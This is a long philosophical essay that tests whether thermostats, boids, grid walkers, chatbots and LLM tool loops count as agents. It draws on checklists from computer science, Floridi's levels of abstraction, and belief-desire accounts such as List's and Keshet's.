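# Are Chatbots and Simple Simulated Agents Really Agents? Tests of Agency and Graded Scales

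## What the question is, and the systems it is asked about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts by defining an agent, in general terms, as a being that can act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. A person acts when they open a window, but not when a gust of wind knocks them over, because the fall merely happens to them.

Engineers and scientists also call some of the things they build agents. Modellers use the word for a boid, a simulated bird that steers by three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their heading and stay near the group. Software companies use it for a language model connected to tools, and people often extend the word to chatbots, which are language models trained to converse. Calling a boid or a chatbot an agent does not settle whether it acts in anything like the sense in which a person does.

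### Three uses of the word

The broadest engineering definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as motors or switches. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides based on the book, lists humans, robots and thermostats as agents. In the slides' notation, an agent implements a function f: P* → A, where P is the set of possible percepts (what the sensors deliver at one moment), P* is the set of all sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions. Almost any device whose output depends on its input fits this definition. That breadth suits a designer, who needs a common description to compare good controllers with bad ones. But the definition is little help with the question of agency, because it uses the word "acts" without explaining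 it.

People who build products on large language models (LLMs) use "agent" in a narrower sense. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025). The goal requirement is weak, since it means only that the loop has a stopping condition, and the goal may come from a user or from another language model. A speaker at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had defined agents as "models using tools in a loop", without mentioning a goal (Willison, 2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, preferred "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which Willison (2025) thought much too vague. He also denies that any of these systems has agency in the human sense, since people can form their own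 goals and answer for what they do. He uses "agent" as the name of a software design, so calling a system an agent in his sense doesn't show that it acts.

Scientists who run simulations use "agent" in a different sense. An agent-based model is a program that represents each member of a population individually instead of tracking totals, and each of these members is an agent. Shalizi, in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, borrows Stuart Kauffman's definition of an agent as "a thing which does things to things". He explains that an agent persists over time, has a state that the modeller finds worth representing, and changes the states of other agents as they change its own. In a model of an epidemic, that state can be a single letter, S for susceptible, I for infected or R for recovered. Agents can represent particles or buildings as well as people, as Shoukat and Moghadas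 (2020) point out in *Agent-Based Modelling*. Shalizi regards the choice of which program objects to call agents as partly a matter of taste. He also distinguishes simulated agents from the software agents that help to manage a power grid, because those do not model anything.

In *Between the motion and the act*, the modeller von Csefalvay (2025) suggests that the engineers' and simulators' senses of "agent" are closer than they look, because simulating and acting are points on a single spectrum of agency. He bases his case on a proposal to connect the two, so that when a simulated supply chain revealed a weak shipping route, it would alert a program that could do something about it. This combination might well be useful, but it would not settle whether the simulated shippers act.

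The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a very broad sense agency is virtually everywhere, because whatever causes a change in something else can be said to act on it. Boids and thermostats are agents in this sense, but so is acid that corrodes metal. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, to mean the performance of intentional actions, and those in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson tie intentional action closely to acting for a reason. In this tradition, an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. Someone who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar has therefore done both things, because turning on the light was intentional. The question for a thermostat that turns on a heater is whether any description makes that event intentional and, if none does, whether some weaker requirement would still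 separate the thermostat from the acid. Some philosophers accept a weaker requirement and credit bacteria with a minimal agency that involves no mental representation of goals.

### How a program updates a simulated agent

Words such as "perceive" and "decide" appear in the technical descriptions as well as in the philosophical dispute, so it helps to know the mechanism they describe. A simulator program holds the state of every agent in memory and advances a clock in discrete ticks. At each tick it runs what Shoukat and Moghadas call a perception-decision-action cycle for every agent. Each step is a function. Perception takes the state of the whole model and returns a percept, such as the coordinates of nearby agents. Decision takes the percept and returns a choice. Action takes the choice and the state of the model and returns the agent's new state. The cycle is the same whether the decision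 function is a line of arithmetic or a neural network.

Craig Reynolds designed the boid to solve a problem in computer animation: drawing a separate path for every bird in a flock is tedious, and the birds tend to collide. In the method that Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, describes, the program stores a position, an orientation and a velocity for each boid and goes through these steps at every tick:

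1. It selects the flockmates within a set radius and gives the nearer ones more weight.
2. It computes three "acceleration requests", each an arrow with a length of at most one. The first points away from flockmates that are too close, the second brings the boid's velocity toward theirs, and the third points to the centre of the neighbouring group.
3. It combines the requests into a single acceleration.
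4. It adjusts the velocity accordingly, within a speed limit, and moves the boid forward.

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the requests. The interactive web page *boids explorer* uses the formula

v ← v_max · normalize(v + w_s f_s + w_a f_a + w_c f_c)

where v is the boid's velocity, the three f terms are the arrows for separation, alignment and cohesion, and the w terms are their weights. Normalizing keeps the direction of the result, and multiplying by v_max sets the speed back to a constant.

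Reynolds found that averaging worked "pretty well" in open air but badly in an emergency, because two opposing requests largely cancel and the boid flies into a wall. He therefore ranked the requests, with collision avoidance first. The program grants them in order until their combined length reaches the boid's maximum acceleration, and trims the last one to fit. If the maximum is 1 and the three requests have lengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, avoidance receives 0.7, velocity matching receives 0.3 and flock centring receives nothing in that tick.

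The resulting flocks look alive. They split to pass an obstacle, and small flocks merge into larger ones, although none of the three rules covers splitting or merging. Reynolds randomized the starting positions and settings, but the rest of the process is deterministic, so the same start always gives the same flight. He still complained, in jest, that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". The boids surprised him even though he had written all their rules, which suggests that surprising behaviour is poor evidence of agency. His program also includes an optional "migratory goal register", a slot in each boid's data where an animator can write a target point. The flock then turns toward that point. Despite the slot's name, it is unclear whether a stored coordinate amounts to a goal.

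A grid walker is simpler still. It is a simulated figure that moves one cell at a time on a grid. Roli reproduces a textbook example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, and the start of its table fits in four lines:

| Percept | Action |
|---|---|
| In A, clean | Move right |
| In A, dirty | Suck |
| In B, clean | Move left |
| In B, dirty | Suck |

At each tick the program looks up the current percept and carries out the action beside it. If the cleaner starts in A and both squares are dirty, it sucks, moves right, sucks, moves left, and then keeps moving right and left forever. These four rows produce clean squares, but none of them specifies that the squares should be clean, so the cleaner has no way to stop when the job is finished. Other grid walkers use a planning program that compares sequences of moves before choosing one, and in some recent simulations a language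 model picks the move.

Simulations of this kind can be run without a computer. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two groups occupy a checkerboard, and an agent moves when the mix of neighbours around it does not meet its criterion. Durán (2019) recounts in *Computer simulations in science and engineering* that Schelling urged his readers to skip the computer and use nickels and pennies. Few people would say that a penny acts when a reader moves it across the board according to a rule. The computerized version has the same rule and the same pattern of moves, so anyone who attributes agency to it has to explain what the computer adds.

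### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they have the network predict each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, a training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After pretraining alone, the network continues text of any kind, so it may follow a question with more questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine it further, for example on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until it reliably replies as a helpful assistant. Efforts to improve models increasingly concentrate on this second stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The assistant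 is best thought of as a character the model portrays, since the same model can produce the lines of a pirate or a villain on request.

When a user sends a message, the surrounding software combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into a context, which it converts into tokens. From the context, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to these probabilities. The software adds that token to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

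A chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation. It seems to remember earlier messages because the software sends them again with each new one. Between messages, the network does no work on the conversation. Within a reply, each token affects the choice of the next, which is a kind of loop, but the loop runs only on the chatbot's own output, so nothing that happens in the world after the message arrives can change the reply.

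### What a tool loop adds

A tool loop is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software for programming tasks. Codex first sends the model a context containing instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs commands on the user's computer), a note on the current folder and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in the folder. If it outputs a tool call, Codex executes the command, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final message, which may take hundreds of rounds.

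The network inside the loop can be the same one that answers single messages, but its situation differs in three ways. Tools let its output change things outside the conversation, such as files on a disk. Repeated calls feed the results back to the model, so a failed command affects what it writes next. The growing context also works as an odd kind of memory. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so it resends the entire history each time. Because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens, Codex replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter substitute. Willison regards the accumulated steps as short-term memory and recommends more tools, such as a place to store notes, for anything that must last longer.

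This arrangement makes it less obvious what the candidate for agency is. Bolin mostly uses "agent" for the program that prepares the model's context and executes its commands. That program chooses almost nothing, while the model chooses the commands but cannot execute them. Perhaps the most natural candidate is the two together, in which case a verdict on the language model alone would not apply to the loop, or vice versa.

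### Five cases, and what an answer could look like

Five systems serve as test cases for the rival accounts of agency. One is the thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off.

| System | What it takes in | What fixes its next step | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Comparison with a set value | The heating, and so the room |
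| Boid | Positions and velocities of nearby boids | Three rules, weighted or ranked | Its own place and velocity in the simulation |
| Grid walker | Its cell, sometimes other cells | A rule table, a planner or a language model | Its position and the contents of the grid |
| Chatbot answering one message | The context | Fixed weights and a random draw | The text of the reply |
| The same model in a tool loop | The context, including tool results | The same weights and draw, many times over | Whatever the tools can reach |

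The cases are useful partly because some of them differ in only one respect. The grid walker can run different decision procedures in the same world. The last two rows, the chatbot and the tool loop, use the same language model in different surroundings. If they get different results on a test, the difference must come from the loop, since the network is identical. Commercial chatbots now often run tools behind the chat window, and when they do they belong in the last row.

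Agency in this sense is distinct from both consciousness and moral responsibility. A system could in principle act without having any experiences, and a dog or a small child can act without being to blame for the result.

An answer could be a yes or no, a degree, or a profile. A yes-or-no test names a condition that a system must meet, such as having beliefs and desires. A graded scale could give a thermostat a little agency and a person a great deal, provided that someone can say what the scale measures. A profile gives separate scores on several dimensions and no overall total. The boid and the chatbot show why a profile might be needed. A boid responds to its surroundings at every tick but follows only three rules, while a chatbot can write about nearly anything but responds to nothing between messages. Ranking one above the other would require deciding how much each of these differences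 counts, and knowing how the two systems work is not enough to decide that.

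## Checklists from computer science

By the mid-1990s computer scientists were calling so many programs agents that Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents: theory and practice*, feared the word would become a "noise" term. They proposed a list of properties that an agent must have, and other researchers drew up their own lists. Anyone can apply such a list by inspecting a system, without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

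### Four properties and a payroll program

What Wooldridge and Jennings call the weak notion of agency covers any hardware or software system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
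- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and does not only respond.

A chatbot clearly has social ability, since it converses in ordinary language. It does poorly on the other three properties, because it produces output only when someone writes to it and takes in only its context. A thermostat runs unattended and responds promptly to the room, but it communicates with nobody. The tool loop comes closest to having all four properties, although a user normally has to start it.

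Simulated agents are harder to judge. Rennard (2006), in *Artificiality in Social Sciences*, applies the four properties to the agents of social simulation. His introductory example is virtual ants that gather corpses into piles. An ant picks up a corpse with probability (k/(k + f))², where f measures how many corpses it has perceived nearby and k is a constant. If k is 0.1, the ant always picks up an isolated corpse (f = 0) but has only a 4% chance of doing so when f is 0.4. A similar formula makes it likely to drop corpses where there are many. The ants exchange no messages, and neither formula has a variable for piles, so they have social ability and pro-activeness only if both terms are defined very loosely. The same is true of boids, which register only one another's positions and velocities.

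Autonomy is the vaguest item on the list. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) explain it by contrasting an agent with an "object" in programming, a bundle of data and procedures that other parts of a program can call on. An agent, unlike an object, decides for itself whether to do what another agent requests. A chatbot can decline a request, but a cash machine also declines when the account is empty, so refusing is evidence of autonomy only if "decides" already means more than following a rule.

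Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of agency, in which designers conceive of the system in terms of mental states such as belief and intention. They acknowledge that such states are easy to attribute. Using an example from Yoav Shoham, they note that one can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. This description is unnecessary because the switch's mechanism is easier to state.

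*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) tests the definitions of an agent then in circulation against a payroll program, which people are reluctant to call an agent. Several definitions did not clearly exclude it, including Russell and Norvig's very broad one. Franklin and Graesser propose that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker usually fails for the same reasons, though one that corrected errors as the user typed might pass.

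On this account, an agenda can be the system's own even if a designer put it there. A thermostat therefore passes, and Franklin and Graesser accept this result, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". A boid also passes, because each turn affects which neighbours it detects at the next tick. A chatbot answering one message is more like the payroll program, because it produces its reply and goes idle. The same model in a tool loop passes, because the commands it writes change the files it later reads. The feedback condition is perhaps the most useful item on any of these lists. It separates the chatbot from the tool loop by a fact that anyone can check, though it also ranks the thermostat above the chatbot. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful, and they suggest narrowing it by adding properties such as learning or mobility.

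### Agency relative to a level of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) make the observer's viewpoint part of the test. Before judging a system, the observer has to fix a level of abstraction, which is the set of features they choose to track. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) compares this with Alan Turing's approach to intelligence. Turing chose an interface, typed conversation, and specified what a machine would have to achieve there, without offering a general definition of intelligence.

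At the coarsest level Floridi considers, an agent is any system that initiates a change in its environment or exerts power on it. A person and an earthquake are indistinguishable at that level, so he rejects it as too broad and adds three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

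The conditions are easier to tell apart in symbols. Let s be the system's state, x an input and T the transition rule, so that the next state is T(s, x). A system is interactive if x affects s and the system also affects its surroundings. It is autonomous if it can change s without an input, and adaptable if the inputs it receives change T.

Floridi illustrates the conditions with what an observer could learn from thirty seconds of video. A rock meets none of them. A pendulum is autonomous, because it swings with no visible stimulus, and a postbox is only interactive. A person meets all three. Longer observation could change these judgments, since someone who watched the rock erode would have to call it interactive. Judgments of autonomy also depend on what the observer can see. If a device changes colour in response to its surroundings, an observer will judge it autonomous unless they can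 see the surroundings too.

### The matchbox machine

The main example is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Each box contains coloured beads, with a colour for each legal move. A human operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes the corresponding move. After the game, the operator adjusts the boxes used (at most five). After a loss, the operator removes the bead drawn from each box. After a draw, the operator returns each bead with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

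Suppose the box for the empty board starts with two beads for each of the three distinct openings (corner, edge and centre), so the chance of a corner opening is 1/3. If Menace opens in the corner and wins, the box gains three corner beads and the chance rises to 5/9; if Menace loses, the box loses one corner bead and the chance falls to 1/5. After enough games, the losing moves have disappeared from the boxes and Menace never loses.

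Floridi judges the machine at three levels. An observer who sees a single game finds it interactive and autonomous but has no evidence that its rule changes. An observer who sees a long series of games can tell from the results that its way of choosing moves is changing, so at this level Menace is adaptable and therefore an agent. An observer who also sees the boxes and the operator's manual can tell that the rule was always to draw a bead at random and adjust the boxes afterwards. Only the contents of the boxes have changed, and they are part of the machine's state. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

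### The three conditions applied

The table applies the conditions to the thermostat, the boid and the chatbot, with two levels of abstraction for the chatbot.

| System | What the observer tracks | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature, set value, heater | Yes | No | No |
| Boid | All positions and velocities, and the rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | Messages and replies in a conversation | Yes | Disputable | Yes |
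| Chatbot | Context, weights and random draws | Yes | Only during a reply | No |

Whether the thermostat counts as adaptable depends on whether the observer can see the set value. Floridi lists a thermostat as adaptable in the video example but does not say why. One possible reason is that turning the dial looks like a change of rule to someone who can't see the dial. The boid meets the undemanding test for autonomy because it keeps flying when no neighbours are in range, much as a pendulum keeps swinging.

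Whether the chatbot is autonomous depends on how strictly one reads the condition. Menace usually moves in response to its opponent, yet Floridi still counts it as autonomous, noting that its choices look nondeterministic from outside. A chatbot would count as autonomous for the same reason, because it draws its tokens at random. If autonomy requires changing without any stimulus, the chatbot is autonomous only while composing a reply, when each token leads to the next without further input.

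A chatbot's adaptability, like Menace's, depends on the level of abstraction. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how far Rome is from Paris and gets an answer in kilometres. The user then tells it to use miles from now on, asks again and gets an answer in miles. To an observer who tracks messages and replies, an interaction has changed the rule that leads from question to answer, which is what adaptability means.

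An observer who also tracks the context and the weights sees no change of rule. Let m be the latest message, h the conversation before it and w the fixed weights. The software draws every reply from the same distribution:

P_w(reply | h, m)

An observer who ignores h, the conversation so far, sees a rule that changes from one message to the next, while one who includes h sees a single rule applied to a growing input. The conversation affects the chatbot's replies much as the beads affect Menace's moves, but the beads stay in their boxes after a game, while a chatbot without a memory feature starts each new conversation with nothing from the old one. If the chatbot answers only one message, the observer has a single reply and no evidence of adaptability at either level.

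*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) similarly contrasts a user's view of an artificial agent with its designer's view, and agents whose controlling tables can change with those whose tables cannot. A chatbot's weights resemble a table that cannot change during use, although each new message changes what the software looks up in it.

Asked which level is the right one, Floridi replies that people choose a level for a purpose and need to defend that purpose. He suggests that a level that hides the code suits commercial software, whose users cannot inspect it, and that a level that includes the code suits open-source software. Awkwardly, this means a company could end a program's agency, at least for those who read the code, by publishing the code without changing what the program does.

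We also can't safely assume that the most detailed level of description is always the right one. A complete description of a brain might well present learning as a change of state under fixed physical laws, and by that standard people would not be adaptable either. Floridi argues similarly that if we denied machines moral agency because their behaviour can be traced to their designers, neuroscience might one day give us grounds to deny it to everyone. So anyone who cites a chatbot's fixed weights as proof that it does not adapt has to explain why the same argument would not apply to a person. The best answer is probably that what a person learns in a conversation usually lasts beyond it.

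### The objection that the lists admit too much

Floridi also discusses a paint that passes the three conditions and is a stranger case than Menace. Its electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. The paint is an agent to an observer who tracks the vibrations and the electrical properties but does not know how the vibrations change the properties.

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that if both people and earthquakes are agents, the word means little more than "cause". But she quotes a coarse definition that Floridi and Sanders reject, so her objection does not apply to their final test. A milder version still applies, because the final test counts matchboxes and paint as agents, and these are hardly more convincing examples than earthquakes.

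Van Lier proposes that an agent should be something that things can be "up to". She applies this idea to self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses and directs robots to test them. Such a laboratory seems autonomous compared with an ordinary automated machine, but it may seem to be only a higher level of automation compared with a scientist, because its equipment and training fix so much of what it can do. She leaves the question open but thinks the word "agent" should at least mark the distinction. She also argues that a chatbot produces meaningful text only with a user who prompts it and checks the result, so the agent, if there is one, is the user and chatbot together. That seems fair for single messages but less convincing for a tool loop that goes through hundreds of rounds on one request.

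One could defend the broad lists by treating agency as a matter of degree. The blog post *Degrees of Agency* (2022) points out that a system can meet any of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. An interactive system, for instance, may be sensitive to few stimuli or many. A thermostat that meets the criteria only to the smallest possible degree is then less of a problem for the lists. The alternative is to keep a yes-or-no test and make the criteria stricter.

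### A stricter threshold

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, raise the bar. They argue that a sharp line is worth having because people treat agents differently from other things. Someone whose cat likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there, and someone who took a language model for an agent like us might trust it with responsibilities that call for one. They model agency on humans and higher animals but require neither life nor consciousness. Their condition is that three factors always influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

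- **Accessible history:** what this individual has learned and achieved over time.
- **Adaptive repertoire:** the ways in which it can interact with its environment, which it can extend or put to new uses.
- **External environment:** everything that is not part of the agent, with the opportunities and obstacles it presents.

The agent's actions and goals must also change the three factors. An agent must be able to form new goals while pursuing those it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack food open with a stone may then try objects it has never seen another monkey open. A thermostat and a boid clearly fail this test, and so does Menace, which accumulates a history of sorts but never gains a new kind of move or a new goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also say that single-celled organisms lack this kind of autonomy, because each organism's reactions seem to depend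 on its type rather than its experience.

They conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents. They examine two systems closely. One is Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues presented in 2023. It connects GPT-4 to four modules, for searching the web, reading documentation, running code and operating laboratory equipment. Given a short instruction, it can plan and carry out a chemical reaction. But its repertoire consists of those four modules, and its memory resets after each experiment, so it lacks an adaptive repertoire and an accessible history.

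The other system is a simulated town in which Park and colleagues had a language model control each inhabitant. These characters are similar to the grid walker but more elaborate. Each begins with a paragraph about its identity, and the program records its experiences, retrieves relevant ones before each action and periodically summarizes them. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, those that accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the characters fit their model within the simulation and could arguably be called genuine agents there. Park and colleagues themselves disclaim genuine agency for them. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or embellished what they retrieved, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that the design would work as well in the open world, where nobody has fixed the effects of every action in advance.

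A simulated figure comes closer to passing than a laboratory system that handles real chemicals. The figures' memory counts as history even though anyone can open the file and read it. Unlike Menace's adaptability, this history doesn't disappear when the observer learns how the system works.

The history condition raises a difficulty, because a person whose brain injury prevents new memories still acts when she opens a window. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could answer that she draws on older memories, but a language model also draws on what it learned in training. To distinguish her from the model, they have to insist that the history belong to an individual, since every copy of the model has the same training results.

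Their verdict concerns designs from 2023, and they expected that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time the paper appeared. A tool loop with lasting memory could satisfy much of the test. The files and services it can change are its external environment. If it saves notes and reads them in later sessions, it has an accessible history, though this history belongs to the model and its notes together. A loop that can run commands on a computer is also less confined than Coscientist, because it can extend its repertoire by writing programs and saving them for reuse. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil saw a first step in this direction in Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft and builds new skills out of old ones.

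New goals are harder to judge. A programming loop may find a broken test and set out to repair it before returning to the feature its user requested. The repair serves the user's goal, but it might still count as a new goal, since the monkey's interest in cracking things open also grew out of its search for food. Evidence that a system's goals depend on its individual history would count for more. One could give two copies of the same system different experiences, let each keep its notes, and then give both the same open-ended task. If they pursued different goals, and the difference could be traced to their experiences, it would be hard to deny that they had met the threshold.

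## Tests that require beliefs and desires, and what exactly is being tested

The checklists leave out beliefs and desires, which many philosophers would mention first. A woman who walks to the kitchen to get tea does so because she wants tea and believes there is some there. The belief and the desire explain why she walks and make the walk reasonable from her point of view. On a long-standing view, an agent is a system whose behaviour can be explained in this way.

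### Three conditions and a small robot

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, turns this view into a test. He builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit on whether groups such as companies can be agents, so the test does not presuppose a brain. An intentional agent must have:

- **Representational states**, which encode how things are and so play the role of beliefs.
- **Motivational states**, which encode how the agent would have things be and so play the role of desires.
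- **A capacity to act on both**, by interacting with its environment in pursuit of its desires and in line with its beliefs.

Pettit illustrates the idea with a small robot that has wheels and mechanisms for grasping and lifting, and that sets fallen cylinders, such as bottles, upright. Bottles vary in size, shape, distance and direction, so the robot has to register these details and adjust its movements to them. The states that register the details work as beliefs. Its goal is to have the bottle upright, a result it reaches from many starting points. If it grasps at a shadow, we can explain the mistake by saying that it took the shadow for a bottle.

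The account in *Group agency and supervenience* (List and Pettit, 2005) also involves rationality and robustness. Rationality means that the states fit together. A robot that represented the same bottle as both standing and lying down would fall short of this. Robustness means that the pattern would hold across a range of possible situations. A robot that accidentally knocked one bottle upright would not thereby have the goal of righting bottles.

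A thermostat meets the three basic conditions. Its temperature reading represents the room, its set value is a target, and it turns the heating on or off to bring the reading to the target. It is robust in a sense, because it does this in both summer and winter, but it tracks only one quantity and has only one response.

The boid is a more doubtful case. At each tick the program uses the positions and velocities of nearby boids, so the boid has something like a representation of its surroundings. A goal is harder to find, because the three rules turn this information directly into an acceleration and nothing in the boid's data describes a result to bring about. Saying that it "wants" to stay near the group also fits its behavior poorly. A bird that wanted company would look for the flock if it were separated. If a boid is moved beyond the radius within which it detects others, all three rules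 produce zero acceleration and it flies on in a straight line, even if that takes it further from the flock.

The boid barely passes when Reynolds's migratory goal register holds a target point, because it then turns toward that point from wherever it is. A grid walker with a planner passes more clearly, since it can store a map and a destination and find another route if someone blocks the first. The vacuum cleaner with the four-row table has percepts but no stored target, so it fails for the same reason as the ordinary boid.

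### Whether a language model has beliefs

Nobody writes beliefs into a language model, so any it has must have arisen in training. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), think this is plausible. People who play board games, invest money or try to get from Prague to Toronto do better with accurate beliefs, and a network that predicts text may too. For example, something that works like a map would help it continue a traveller's account of a journey to Toronto. States that track the world could therefore develop as a by-product of reducing prediction error, even though the training program never checks for them.

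Levinstein and Herrmann think the question is largely empirical. List mentions as supporting evidence Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that language models encode places and dates in a form that persists when the prompt changes.

The case against language models having beliefs and desires starts from the inconsistency of their answers. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) emphasizes that slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's answer dramatically, and that a model may give contradictory answers to the same question asked twice. This is evidence against the model having beliefs, since we would hardly say a person had an opinion if their answer changed with every rephrasing.

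Variation across rewordings is stronger evidence against stable beliefs than variation across repeated runs. Suppose a model, asked when a bridge opened, has a 0.9 probability of answering 1932 and a 0.1 probability of answering 1933. If someone asks it twice, the answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, although nothing in the model has changed. The model could still have a stable belief, held with some uncertainty. But if a trivial rewording reduces the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.2, there is no single degree of confidence to attribute to the model. Phrasing also sways people, so the strength of this evidence depends on how large and how common such shifts are. A model might well have a stable belief about the capital of France but none about when the bridge opened.

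A false answer is weaker evidence against a model having beliefs than it seems, because predicting text is a different task from telling the truth. A network that predicts the posts of someone who thinks the Earth is flat has to produce false sentences, and it may do this better if it has accurate information about the Earth. This makes beliefs harder to rule out, but it also means we can't simply infer them from what the model writes.

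### Choice and causal control

In his paper on free will, List extends the test. He uses "free will" to mean the ordinary capacity that distinguishes a person who signs a contract in normal circumstances from one who acts under a compulsion. It requires that the system be an intentional agent, have alternative possibilities to choose from, and have causal control over what it does.

Causal control means that the agent's intentional states are "difference-making causes" of its actions. For a mental state to be such a cause, two counterfactuals must hold:

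1. Without the mental state, the person would not have acted in that way.
2. With the mental state, the person would still have acted in that way had the circumstances been slightly different.

List gives the example of a committee member who raises his arm to vote yes. He would not raise it without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would raise it even if the room were slightly warmer. The exact pattern of activity in his brain is a poorer candidate for the cause, because raising his arm did not require that exact pattern. If a few neurons had fired differently, he could still have had the same intention and raised his arm.

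One could run the same test on a tool loop. Suppose the model writes in its context that it will repair a broken test, and then edits the file containing it. An experimenter could replace this plan with one that leaves the test alone, and see whether the edit disappears. The experimenter could then restore the plan, change irrelevant details such as folder names, and see whether the edit comes back. If the loop edits the file regardless of what the plan contains, the written plan did not cause the edit.

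A thermostat passes this test easily. If someone lowers the set value far enough, the heating stays off, and if they leave it alone, the heating comes on in any room that is cold enough. List still excludes the thermostat, because he attributes free will only where treating the system as a choice-making agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, and a mechanical description of the thermostat is simpler and leaves nothing out. Where the agent-based explanation does succeed, List takes its success as evidence that the system has a real capacity, whereas Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" inspired the idea, tends to treat that success as the definition of having the capacity.

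List says the same of a chess computer, since one can describe it as a fixed function from each position to the next. This claim seems less secure, because nobody could write that function out position by position, and the short way to state it is to say that the computer picks the move with the highest value. List acknowledges in a footnote that a rule that has to mention the computer's objective may not have eliminated choice. The planning grid walker raises the same difficulty.

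One objection to the condition of alternative possibilities is that a computer in a given exact state can do only one thing next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many replies could follow from a chatbot's conversation so far, but only one can follow once we specify its weights, its context and the random numbers that the software will use. He thinks the possibilities that matter for free will are those at the level where we describe the system as an agent.

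A tossed coin can also land either way if we describe it coarsely enough, but it doesn't choose how to land. List can say that the coin is not an agent in the first place. But then the result depends mostly on his first condition, intentional agency, and the openness of the outcome adds little evidence of its own.

### Sampling and choosing

The random draw of each token is the part of a chatbot's mechanism that looks most like choosing among options. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the resemblance is superficial, because a draw makes the output unpredictable without making it anybody's own decision.

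On Keshet's account, the agency that matters for moral responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Intrinsic intentionality means having states that are about something for the system itself. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Self-attributed action is the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own and answer for them. Keshet argues that language models have neither. He extends this to models that generate several lines of reasoning and keep the most frequent answer, since they select that answer without endorsing it.

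He is right about the random draw of tokens, and List would agree, since neither of them thinks free will consists in being unpredictable. The software could always take the most probable token instead, and it would be odd if that made a chatbot more or less of an agent.

Keshet holds that a system governed by statistical correlations does not respond to reasons. List disagrees, pointing out that a human body can also be described completely in terms of cells and signals, and that this doesn't make it wrong to explain a vote by the voter's reasons. To resist the comparison, Keshet must claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. He relies on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols need a connection to the world to have meanings of their own. Harnad's argument has less force against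 a tool loop, because its commands change real files and it receives their failures as results.

Part of Keshet's case rests on how developers train these models. He says that they learn to predict given text and that sampling plays no role in training. That is true of pretraining. But in reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, the model generates its own answers, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An argument from training has to account for both stages.

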